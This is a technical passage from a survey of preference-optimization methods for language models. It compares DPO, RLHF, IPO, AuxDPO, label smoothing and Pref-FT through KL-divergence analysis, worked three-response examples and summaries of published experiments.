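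As with either direction of KL, minimizing the pairwise loss over all pairs leads to $\pi^{\ast}$ if the model can represent it. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the problem is convex and has a single solution when the sampling distribution and the reference policy both give every response some probability. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even if the preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. The dispute is therefore about policies that don't match $\pi^{\ast}$.

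*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when a model is misspecified, the best available policy may bear little resemblance to the target, even if training directly minimizes a KL divergence to it. DPO adds a further problem because it selects the policy that best predicts preferences, which may not be the policy in the family closest to $\pi^{\ast}$. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that ruling this out would take an extra assumption, roughly that a policy's predictions always get worse in proportion to its distance from the target.

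### The running example with reference pairs

The restricted policy from the running example has probabilities proportional to $(0.6,\, 0.3e^{t},\, 0.1e^{-t})$. Two draws from the reference policy give A and B 36% of the time, A and C 12%, and B and C 6%. The remaining pairs contain the same response twice and carry no information. At $\beta = 1$, the policy's margins are $t$ for B over A, $-t$ for C over A and $2t$ for B over C. The corresponding true reward differences are 1, 1 and 0.

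*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the gradient in a form that makes the minimum easy to find. Each pair contributes the true preference probability minus the predicted one, multiplied by the gradient of the margin. In the example, the minimum is where

$$0.36\,[\sigma(1) - \sigma(t)] - 0.12\,[\sigma(1) - \sigma(-t)] + 0.12\,[\sigma(0) - \sigma(2t)] = 0.$$

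The last coefficient is twice 0.06 because the margin between B and C changes twice as fast as $t$. The solution is $t \approx 0.313$, which is close to the forward KL solution at 0.345 and well below the reverse KL solution at 0.62.

Swapping the arguments of the pairwise divergence in every term moves the minimum only to $t \approx 0.343$, which is even closer to the forward KL solution, so the divergence's forward form does not explain why the minimum is near that solution. When the predicted and true margins are close, both directions approximately equal the squared error in the margin multiplied by $p^{\ast}(1-p^{\ast})/2$. The minimum depends more on the pair weights than on the direction, and pairs from another source would have different weights.

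The agreement with forward KL also depends on $\beta$. The loss depends on the policy only through the margins, in which $t$ always appears multiplied by $\beta$, so its minimum is at $t = 0.313/\beta$. The two KL solutions don't scale this way. With the same rewards and pairs:

| Solution | $t$ at $\beta = 1$ | (A, B, C) at $\beta = 1$ | $t$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | (A, B, C) at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
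| Least forward KL | 0.35 | (0.55, 0.39, 0.06) | 0.88 | (0.44, 0.53, 0.03) |
| DPO, reference pairs | 0.31 | (0.55, 0.38, 0.07) | 3.13 | (0.08, 0.92, 0.0006) |
| Least reverse KL | 0.62 | (0.50, 0.46, 0.04) | 10.0 | (0.0001, 0.9999, 0.0000) |

At $\beta = 0.1$, a commonly used value, DPO gives C almost no probability, and its policy is much closer to the reverse KL solution than to the forward one. The cause is the same flattening that weakens the mass-covering argument in the many-response limit. Once C is very unlikely, lowering its log-probability by another 1 adds 0.25 to the forward KL but only about 0.012 to the pairwise loss, which is too little in this example to keep C's probability from falling close to zero.

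### When unbalanced pairs reverse a preference

Gopalan and colleagues built a three-response example in which DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction. Responses 1, 2 and 3 have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $(e^{\theta}, e^{-\theta}, 1)$, so it can make response 1 more likely only by making the best response, response 2, less likely.

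Suppose most of the data compare responses 1 and 3. The judge usually prefers response 1, and the policy can match this only with a positive $\theta$. A positive $\theta$ lowers the probability of response 2 below that of response 1, even though the judge would prefer response 2 to either of the others. It also lowers the average reward. This happens even though the labels are perfect and unlimited and the optimizer finds the exact minimum of the loss.

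Their analysis assumes a large $\beta$, but in this family the margins are exactly linear in $\theta$, so the reversal happens at any $\beta$. The following values are for $\beta = 1$:

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Least forward KL to the target | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 2.28 |
| Least reverse KL to the target (RLHF) | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |
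| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, pair 1–3 ten times as common as each other pair | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| DPO, only pair 1–3 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |

Both directions of KL favour response 2, so neither "mode-seeking" nor "mass-covering" describes this failure. RLHF with an accurate reward can't lower the average reward, because it can always keep the reference policy without a penalty.

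If the other two pairs are equally common, the reversal starts when pair 1–3 is about 3.65 times as common as each of them. Pairs sampled from the reference policy wouldn't cause it here, because a uniform policy produces all three pairs equally often. But real datasets often have only one pair for each prompt, which is as unbalanced as a prompt's data can be. Whether this does any harm depends on what the model learns from other prompts, since all prompts train the same parameters.

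### AuxDPO

To correct for misspecification, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of every response in the data during training. The offsets can account for reward differences that the policy can't express. Unrestricted offsets could also account for the differences it can express and leave the policy unchanged, so AuxDPO allows only offsets that wouldn't change the RLHF solution. It identifies these with a linear approximation around the reference policy.

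In the three-response example, the allowed offsets are those that give responses 1 and 2 the same bonus. With a bonus of 1.5 and $\beta\theta = -0.5$, the total rewards are $(1, 2, 0)$. These have the correct differences, so they minimize the loss whatever the pair counts are. The guarantee is for large $\beta$, where RLHF's optimum is also at $\beta\theta = -0.5$. At $\beta = 1$, RLHF's optimum is at about $-1.0$, so AuxDPO's value has the right sign but is only about half as large.

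They compared AuxDPO with other methods by training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and testing it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO (a variant that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed) to 31.7%, and AuxDPO to 39.3%. AuxDPO improved on the original model in all ten subjects they list, while DPO did worse than the original in five. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the gap between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller (46.6% versus 52.0%).

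They also measured how often each model gave the better response in a pair the higher score. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, again after training on UltraFeedback, the changes from the original model's accuracy were:

| Model | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +14.3% | +32.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +14.1% | +43.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −8.2% | +18.4% |

AuxDPO wasn't best everywhere: IPO was slightly ahead for Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback.

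The most relevant test varied the number of trainable parameters. If misspecification is what hurts DPO, as Gopalan and colleagues argue, AuxDPO's advantage should be clearest in the most restricted models. Consistent with this, they report that AuxDPO did much better than DPO when they trained only the last block of the network, or small adapters inside it.

The theory is difficult to apply to full models, though, because a large model has far more parameters than a dataset has responses, so the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities are very likely linearly independent. If so, only a zero offset satisfies the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the constraint with a soft penalty on each batch, which allows nonzero offsets. These may help simply by giving the policy slack on pairs it can't fit, including mislabelled ones.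 The language-model experiments didn't vary the pair counts or measure how much of the target each policy covered, so they don't distinguish between these explanations.

### One label per pair

The number of responses in a comparison, $K$, is separate from the number of judgments per pair. The population loss above assumes enough judgments to determine $p^{\ast}$. Most datasets have one judgment per pair, which makes the observed preference probability either 0 or 1. The pair's term is then $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$, which keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows, so it has no minimum at any finite margin.

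Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues centred their criticism of DPO on this. If judges prefer $y$ to $y'$ 80% of the time, a few judgments may still all favour $y$. Three judgments would be unanimous in 52% of cases. The policy that best fits unanimous judgments gives the losing response zero probability, however strong the regularization. The judgments may also be wrong. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the noise in preference labels at 20% to 40%, for both human and language-model annotators.

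The margin can grow without limit only if the rejected response's probability approaches zero. The chosen response's probability can't exceed one, which caps its implicit reward, but the rejected response's log-probability has no lower bound. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that the loss is lowest when the rejected response's probability is close to zero, whatever the probability of the chosen one. In the running example, raising B's probability from 0.3 to 1 adds only 1.2 to its log-probability. Real text has much more room to increase, since a response of several hundred tokens may start from a log-probability of −200. The margin can therefore grow for some time by raising the chosen response's probability or lowering the rejected one's.

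Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse a dataset of pairs that share no responses, with a separate parameter for each response. Every global optimum gives all rejected responses zero probability. The chosen responses need only nonzero probability, however small, and the rest can go to responses outside the data. If the only label in the running example says that B beats A, the policies $(0, 0.99, 0.01)$ and $(0, 0.01, 0.99)$ have the same loss. The data no longer determine a target for the policy to cover or concentrate on.

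Fisch and colleagues point out that $\beta$ affects how quickly training approaches such a solution but not where it ends. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) describes $\beta$ as the sharpness of a soft hinge. The gradient fades once a pair's log-ratio difference (the margin divided by $\beta$) is several times $1/\beta$. Its weight falls to 1% at a difference of about 4.6 if $\beta = 1$ and at about 46 if $\beta = 0.1$, so a small $\beta$ lets training push a pair much further apart before the gradient fades. *C2-DPO* explains the weak restraint in another way, noting that the same loss also follows from an optimization problem whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset.

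Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect on small problems. With three responses, one label for each pair and a consistent ranking, DPO ended with all the probability on the winner at every regularization strength they tried. The same would often happen to an unrestricted policy in the running example. If a judge labels each of the three pairs once, the chance of winning both comparisons is 37% for B, 37% for C and 7% for the evasive answer A. A response that wins both gets all the probability in the limit. In the remaining 20% of cases, the labels form a cycle and the best fit is the reference policy. The target at $\beta = 1$, however, gives all three responses a substantial share of the probability.

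A larger experiment used 1,000 equally good responses and a uniform reference policy, so the correct policy was also uniform. Trained on 1,000 randomly sampled preferences, DPO concentrated probability on a few responses that happened to win their comparisons and pushed many losers down to probabilities around $e^{-57}$. Strengthening the regularization made little difference. This is mode collapse in the everyday sense, even though the target was uniform and the loss had a forward form. With 100 responses and more data, DPO approached the uniform policy, so the collapse was due to too few labels.

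Their alternative is identity preference optimization (IPO). They show that RLHF and DPO in effect maximize the log-odds that a response is preferred, and log-odds become infinite when a preference is certain. IPO maximizes the probability of being preferred, which can't exceed one. For each pair, its loss is proportional to

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

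where $\tau$ has the role of $\beta$. The loss has a minimum at a finite difference, and a larger $\tau$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. With two responses that start out equally likely and a judge who always prefers the first, DPO gives the first a probability of 1 at any $\beta$, while IPO at $\tau = 1$ gives it 0.62. In the experiment with 1,000 responses, IPO stayed close to uniform once $\tau$ was large enough.

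RLHF could in principle overfit in the same way. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it usually avoids this because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize.

### What early stopping and label smoothing change

Training may never get near any of these optima. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, point out that the gradient from a single random label, without smoothing, is an unbiased estimate of the gradient with the true preference probability. So during the first pass through a dataset, each update follows the gradient of the population loss on average. The model can begin to memorize individual labels when training returns to the same pairs. A network also shares parameters across prompts, so judgments on similar pairs partly serve as repeated judgments of one pair. A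 model that can't tell these pairs apart has to assign them a preference probability somewhere between 0 and 1.

Early stopping can therefore prevent much of the damage, which is why Im and Li analyse training after a finite number of steps in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* But stopping early doesn't supply the missing information about the target, and the final policy then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on $\beta$. Fisch and colleagues add that no single stopping time suits every pair. In a simple model that represents text by its word counts, the chosen response loses probability faster when it resembles the rejected one. Stopping early enough to protect such pairs leaves pairs whose responses differ more underfitted.

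Label smoothing makes the optimal margin finite. It treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and adds the loss for the opposite label with weight $\varepsilon$. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives the resulting gradient weight, which reaches zero when the predicted preference probability equals $1-\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that happens at a margin of 2.2. With a finite margin, $\beta$ again limits how far the policy moves, but the limit can be very loose. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's can still grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, compared with about 150 for IPO at $\tau = 0.1$.

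Huang and colleagues show that smoothing also introduces an error when labels are plentiful, because it pulls the fitted preference probability towards one half. In the running example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the 73% preference for B over A becomes 68%. The amount of smoothing should depend on how certain each preference is, but this is hard to estimate because most prompts appear only once or a few times in a dataset. Their method estimates it from how often the model's predictions at a given confidence level disagree with the labels.

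Chowdhury and colleagues remove the bias with a loss called rDPO, which subtracts the opposite-label term that smoothing adds. If labels flip at a known rate, the rDPO loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on clean labels. But the subtraction makes the problem worse for a single label that a flexible model can memorize. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gradient weight never falls below 0.125, so the loss decreases without bound as the margin grows. In their experiments on film reviews and Anthropic-HH, rDPO was still more robust to flipped labels than smoothed DPO, which suggests that those models stopped well short of memorizing their labels.

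## The argument that pushing down rejected responses makes DPO mode-seeking

The mode-seeking argument starts from DPO's gradient, which pushes down the probability of rejected responses. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability a rejected response loses has to go to other responses. Tajwar and colleagues argue that it goes mainly to those that are already most likely. This would make DPO mode-seeking in their sense, meaning that it quickly builds up probability on a subset of the good responses.

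They sort training methods mainly by two properties:

| Methods | Sample from the current policy | Push some responses down |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, REINFORCE (reinforcement learning) | Yes | Yes |
| Online best-of-N, online reward-weighted regression | Yes | No |
| DPO, IPO | No | Yes |
| Pref-FT, offline best-of-N, offline reward-weighted regression | No | No |

Best-of-N trains on the best of $N$ sampled responses, and reward-weighted regression trains on all of them, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. Pref-FT uses the same dataset as DPO but does supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen responses, so comparing the two should show the effect of pushing down the rejected ones.

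Tajwar and colleagues call the methods in the bottom row mode-covering and all the others mode-seeking. For methods that sample from the current policy, the mode-seeking label follows from the identity by which RLHF minimizes reverse KL. They acknowledge that DPO and IPO do not minimize reverse KL, so these two need a separate argument.

### Training on chosen responses alone

Their Lemma 6.3 covers the bottom row. Suppose a method samples responses from the reference policy and maximizes their log-probability with non-negative weights $F(y)$. Then

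$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[F(y)\log \pi(y)\big] = c\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi \Vert \pi) + \text{constant}, \qquad \tilde\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,F(y),$$

with $c > 0$. This is a forward KL, but $\tilde\pi$ is the tilted target only if the weights are proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Pref-FT's weights are very different. If both responses in a pair come from the reference policy, $F(y)$ is twice the probability that $y$ beats another reference sample. That can't exceed two, so even a perfect fit at most doubles any response's probability. Best-of-N can multiply it by at most $N$. The tilted target has no such cap.

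So DPO and Pref-FT differ in their optima as well as in whether they push down rejected responses. If DPO moves further from the reference policy, that may simply be because its optimum is further away.

### What the lemma on negative gradients proves

Lemma 6.2 is the part of the argument that applies to DPO. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, and consider the update

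$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(c_1 g_w - c_2 g_l).$$

DPO has $c_1 = c_2$, and Pref-FT has $c_2 = 0$. For a small step, including the negative term changes the log-ratio of the chosen response to the rejected one by an additional

$$\eta\, c_2 \big(\Vert g_l \Vert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big).$$

The extra term can be negative if the two gradients point in similar directions. The proof uses the fact that the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a policy's own samples. When rejected responses are averaged this way, $g_w \cdot g_l$ vanishes and only the squared length remains, so at least one rejected response must make the extra term non-negative. The lemma is therefore that, for any model, there is some dataset on which the log-ratio grows at least as fast with the negative term as without it.

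A particular dataset may not be one of these. According to the lemma, the advantage also lasts throughout training, but the proof evaluates both runs at the same parameters at every step, and their parameters differ after the first step. The proof therefore covers only a single step from a shared starting point.

A larger log-ratio doesn't mean the chosen response became more likely, since the rejected one may have fallen faster. To ensure that the chosen response becomes more likely, Tajwar and colleagues add the condition $g_w \cdot g_l \le 0$. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) examines the same inner product under the name "gradient entanglement". With equal weights, a small step raises the chosen response only if $g_w \cdot g_l \le \Vert g_w \Vert^2$, and lowers the rejected one only if $g_w \cdot g_l \le \Vert g_l \Vert^2$. The paper points out that if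 the gradients are positively correlated and similar in length, one condition can easily hold while the other fails. Two answers to the same prompt often share much of their wording, so positive correlation is common.

The lemma's main weakness as an argument for mode-seeking is that it considers only two responses, while mode-seeking concerns how probability is divided among several good ones. Before the lemma, Tajwar and colleagues say that the probability taken from rejected responses goes disproportionately to the current mode, but neither the lemma's statement nor its proof covers this.

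### One step along each KL divergence

The theorem that does compare several responses, Theorem 6.5, is about the KL divergences themselves. It gives every response its own logit, an adjustable score that a softmax turns into a probability. Let $p$ be the current policy and $q$ the target. One gradient step changes the logit of response $y$ by

$$\text{forward KL:}\quad \eta\,\big(q(y) - p(y)\big),$$

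$$\text{reverse KL:}\quad \eta\, p(y)\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)\right].$$

Under forward KL, the size of the update to a response depends on how much probability the response is missing. Under reverse KL, it depends on the log-ratio between the response's current and target probabilities, multiplied by the current probability, so a rare response moves slowly even when it is far below its target.

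In the running example, the two steps are almost identical, because the target keeps B three times as likely as C. To see a difference, make C better than B. With rewards of $(0, 2.2, 3.3)$ and $\beta = 1$, the target is $(0.10, 0.45, 0.45)$. One step with $\eta = 1$ from the reference policy gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Change in logit, forward KL | −0.50 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
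| Probability after the step | 0.426 | 0.408 | 0.166 |
| Change in logit, reverse KL | −0.59 | +0.36 | +0.23 |
| Probability after the step | 0.373 | 0.485 | 0.142 |
| Target | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

Both steps make both good answers more likely. The forward step favours C, which is further below its target, whereas the reverse step favours B, which was already more likely, and pushes it past its target. B starts three times as likely as C, and the two should end up equally likely, but after the reverse step B is 3.4 times as likely.

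This illustrates the second of the theorem's three cases. When two responses have the same target probability, and it is well above both current probabilities, reverse KL favours the response that is currently more likely. In the third case, the shared target is far below both current probabilities, and reverse KL pushes the more likely response down harder than forward KL does.

In the remaining case, two responses are equally likely but have different targets. Tajwar and colleagues summarize this case by saying that reverse KL moves probability more aggressively, but their proof requires the current probability to be above the logarithmic mean of the two targets, so at least one response must be above its target. If both responses have a probability of 0.1 and their targets are 0.4 and 0.2, forward KL separates their logits by 0.20 and reverse KL by only 0.07. Good responses that the reference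 policy rarely gives are usually below their targets, as in this example. The comparison also assumes equal learning rates, whereas the RLHF objective multiplies the reverse KL by $\beta$.

Tajwar and colleagues explain on the paper's website that the theorem applies to the first few gradient steps, not to where training ends up. DPO follows neither of these updates, so we have to derive its update separately.

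### One DPO pair when every response has its own logit

Let $f(y)$ be the logit of response $y$, so that $\log \pi(y) = f(y) - \log \sum_{y'} e^{f(y')}$. The sum is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels from the margin:

$$\text{margin} = \beta\big[f(y_w) - f(y_l)\big] - \beta\big[f_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - f_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big].$$

Only two logits remain. With $a = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$, a descent step adds $a$ to the chosen response's logit and subtracts $a$ from the rejected one's. Every other logit stays where it is. The new probabilities are

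$$\pi'(y_w) = \frac{\pi(y_w)\,e^{a}}{N}, \qquad \pi'(y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_l)\,e^{-a}}{N}, \qquad \pi'(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{N} \text{ for all others},$$

where $N$ makes them sum to one. Since $N$ lies between $e^{-a}$ and $e^{a}$, the chosen response always gains and the rejected one always loses. All the other responses change by the same factor, so their ratios stay fixed. The likeliest of them receives the largest share of any freed probability, but only in proportion to what it already had.

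The mode-seeking argument fails here because the positive half of the gradient cancels the effect it relies on. Pushing down a rejected response on its own raises every other logit in proportion to that response's probability, which does favour the mode. Pushing up the chosen response lowers the other logits in the same proportions. DPO gives the two halves equal weight. Take four responses with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose that the judge preferred the last to the first. With $a = 0.5$:

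| Update | Rejected | Likelier bystander | Other bystander | Chosen | Ratio of bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.50 |
| Push down only | 0.305 | 0.359 | 0.228 | 0.108 | 1.58 |
| Push up only | 0.355 | 0.280 | 0.196 | 0.170 | 1.43 |
| Both (DPO) | 0.267 | 0.331 | 0.220 | 0.182 | 1.50 |

The bystanders gain probability in the DPO row because the rejected response had much more probability to lose than the chosen one gained. They gain when $\pi(y_l) > e^{a}\,\pi(y_w)$ and otherwise lose. This contradicts a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which states that the probability of a response outside the data stays exactly the same, when in fact only its logit does.

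Pushing down the rejected response also doesn't always help the chosen one. If the chosen and rejected responses each have 5% of the probability and a third response has the other 90%, a small step of Pref-FT, which only pushes up the chosen response, raises its log-probability 1.7 times as fast as a DPO step does. This is because Pref-FT takes probability from the third response, while DPO doesn't change that response's logit.

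This calculation is only a baseline, because real networks share parameters between responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* tested how well it holds for real networks. After one step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed. However, responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, and with many pairs the updates interfered with each other. A response is also a sequence of tokens, each with its own softmax, and pushing down at the token level can still favour the mode.

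*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the update with shared parameters for a model whose log-probabilities relative to the reference are linear in a set of features. The normalizing terms cancel again, and the update moves the parameters in the direction of the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. A response that is neither chosen nor rejected gains probability relative to other such responses if its features point in that direction, and it can be the most likely of them or a very rare one.

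### The first step over a whole dataset

Training DPO on a single pair doesn't favour the likelier of the responses outside that pair, but training on a whole dataset might still favour the likelier of two good responses. It does so at the start of training, and so does Pref-FT, which fine-tunes only on the preferred responses.

Suppose that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, which is also where training starts. Every margin is zero, so every pair has weight $\tfrac{1}{2}$. Because the chosen and rejected responses together are just samples from the policy, their log-probability gradients average to zero. The average gradients of the two groups are therefore equal and opposite, and the expected DPO gradient is

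$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_w - g_l\big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}[g_w],$$

which is $\beta$ times the gradient of Pref-FT. This holds for any differentiable model. On average, then, the first DPO step moves the model in exactly the same direction as training on the chosen responses alone. The rejected responses may still reduce the noise in the gradient, and Tajwar and colleagues suggest that a lower-variance signal could be the statistical benefit of the negative gradient.

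In the modified example, both methods change the logits of A, B and C by $-0.20$, $+0.13$ and $+0.07$ at $\beta = 1$. Like reverse KL, both methods favour B over C. They do so because B appears three times as often as C in reference samples and so has more chances to win. Pref-FT favours B even though it minimizes a forward KL, because C has much lower probability in the distribution it fits than in the tilted target.

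In later steps, Pref-FT stops at the distribution of the chosen responses, $(0.40, 0.43, 0.17)$, while DPO continues until its margins match the rewards, which happens at the target, $(0.10, 0.45, 0.45)$. So with enough comparisons and training, DPO gives C more than twice as much probability as Pref-FT, even though DPO is supposedly mode-seeking and Pref-FT mode-covering. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) analyses DPO's convergence in this setting of one logit per response. It proves a linear rate when pairs are sampled uniformly, meaning that the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step.

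Pan and colleagues give a formula for the optimum that shows how DPO can go beyond its chosen responses. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the loss is lowest at

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses from the reference policy, this is $\pi_w$, the distribution that Pref-FT learns. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of a response's frequency among the chosen responses to its frequency among the rejected ones is raised to the tenth power, so a response that is 1.5 times as common among the chosen responses has its weight multiplied by 58.

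### Offline experiments with and without the negative gradient

Tajwar and colleagues' experiments show that this contrast often helps. Their simplest task is a bandit problem in which a transformer with 0.9 million parameters writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and receives the average of the tokens' rewards. The reference policy mostly produces tokens near number 15. One reward function peaks at token 70, which by their formula has a probability of roughly 0.2% under the reference policy, and another peaks at token 20, which has about 1.5%.

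All methods trained on a fixed dataset of reference samples. With the distant peak, IPO found a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the reference than best-of-N or reward-weighted regression. Offline contrastive training reached an average reward of 0.82 out of a possible 1 in that setting. With the nearby peak, the gap between IPO and the best method without a negative gradient was smaller. In a simpler version with one-token responses, best-of-N beat IPO on the nearby peak.

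They also added a negative gradient to best-of-N. This is the cleanest test of pushing down because they changed nothing else. The modified version did much better for both reward functions and closed the gap to IPO. It isn't a close model of DPO, though, because it pushes down nine responses for each one it pushes up. With one logit per response, the effects of pushing up and pushing down on all other responses would no longer cancel, and the likelier of those responses would gain probability. The loss was also unstable enough that they stopped pushing a response down once its probability fell below a threshold.

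The next set of tasks used language models and rewarded responses for their length:

| Task | What the judge prefers | Training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shortest response | Samples from the reference policy | DPO well ahead of Pref-FT |
| Skew Length | The shortest response | 95% truncated to short lengths | DPO well ahead of Pref-FT |
| Mode Length | Close to the average length of 203 | Samples from the reference policy | About equal |

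Offline DPO reached an average length of 1.0 on Min Length, which is practically optimal, and 11.8 (± 14.0) on Skew Length. Tajwar and colleagues show Pref-FT's results only as curves, so it is harder to tell how much worse it did.

They then trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, two datasets of general instructions, and scored the responses with a separate reward model. On both datasets, DPO improved the average reward much more than Pref-FT did. DPO also produced a large gap between the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, while Pref-FT's gap stayed near zero. Even at its optimum, Pref-FT's objective produces only a small gap. In the original running example, the optimum raises the log-ratio of B to A by only 0.45, whereas the tilted target at $\beta = 0.1$ raises it by 10.

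The tuning may have favoured DPO somewhat. The paper lists five learning rates and four values of $\beta$ for DPO, or 20 possible combinations, but only four learning rates for Pref-FT. That probably doesn't explain the large differences on the length tasks.

More importantly, these tasks don't test the mode-seeking claim. The bandit rewards each have a single peak, and Min Length and Skew Length both reward one extreme, so a method that covered the whole target would look much the same as one that settled on its highest peak. On AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, many different answers could be good, but average reward doesn't show how many of them a model still gives. The experiments are good evidence that offline training benefits from rejected responses when the best responses are rare under the reference policy. To show mode-seeking, they would need several separate groups of good responses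 and a measure of how much probability each received.

### What the negative half does later in training

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated the two halves of DPO's gradient over a whole training run. They approximated the finished model's most likely answers to held-out prompts by picking the most likely token at each step. At each earlier checkpoint, they then calculated whether each half of the gradient was moving the model towards or away from those answers.

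They also ran the test on negative preference optimization, an unlearning method that only pushes responses down. Its gradient pointed towards the final answers throughout training, so pushing down can steer a model towards particular outputs when nothing opposes it. But when Pythia-2.8B was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback and answered new prompts from the same dataset, most of the movement towards the final answers came from the positive half of the gradient, and the negative half had no clear effect in that direction. If pushing down made the model's most likely answers even more likely, we would expect the negative half to have a clear effect here.

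It did show up on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which were not part of training. Early in training, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers and the negative half moved it away, and later they swapped roles. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change. Removing the negative half early in training lowered the win rate, and so did removing the positive half later, so each half helped even while it moved the model away from its final answers.

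Wang and colleagues used this to design a schedule that gradually shifts weight from the positive half to the negative one. This schedule achieved higher win rates than standard DPO on AlpacaEval, including with Llama3-8B. But unequal weights remove the cancellation that keeps the ratios between bystanders fixed in the one-logit model. Once the negative half has more weight, more likely bystanders gain probability relative to less likely ones, so the schedule could reduce diversity while improving win rates.

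### When the advantage over supervised training grows or disappears

The benefit of rejected responses is easiest to see when the chosen ones are worse than what the model can already produce. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, filtered UltraFeedback so that it contained only responses from models weaker than Llama 3, and then trained two Llama 3 models on it. These are average scores over eight benchmarks:

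| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Supervised, on weak chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO, on the same pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

DPO's gains were small, but supervised training on the same chosen responses clearly made the model worse. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes the same pattern in a reasoning model. More supervised training on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B made the model worse, while pairing those traces with even worse responses gave DPO a useful training signal.

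In a controlled test, Geng and colleagues counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 per response before training. Supervised training on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the count to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it close to its starting value, at 6.1.

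DPO could not have produced this result if each response had a separate logit, because no response in the data had close to 81 headings. Features shared across responses can explain it. If the chosen response differs from the rejected one mainly in having more headings, each step increases the weight on that feature, and responses with the most headings gain the most. The model moved far from its old mode and from everything in its training data.

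The advantage over supervised training disappears in several situations. On Mode Length, the best responses were already common under the reference policy, so Pref-FT needed to change the policy only a little. In Pan and colleagues' formula, the advantage disappears at $\beta = 1$ when the rejected responses come from the reference policy. They also studied a setting where the chosen responses are fixed and high-quality and the rejected ones are sampled from the current policy during training. They found that DPO behaves essentially like supervised training on the chosen responses in this setting, again because log-probability gradients average to zero over a policy's own samples. If the pairs have similar weights, pushing down such samples has almost no net effect.

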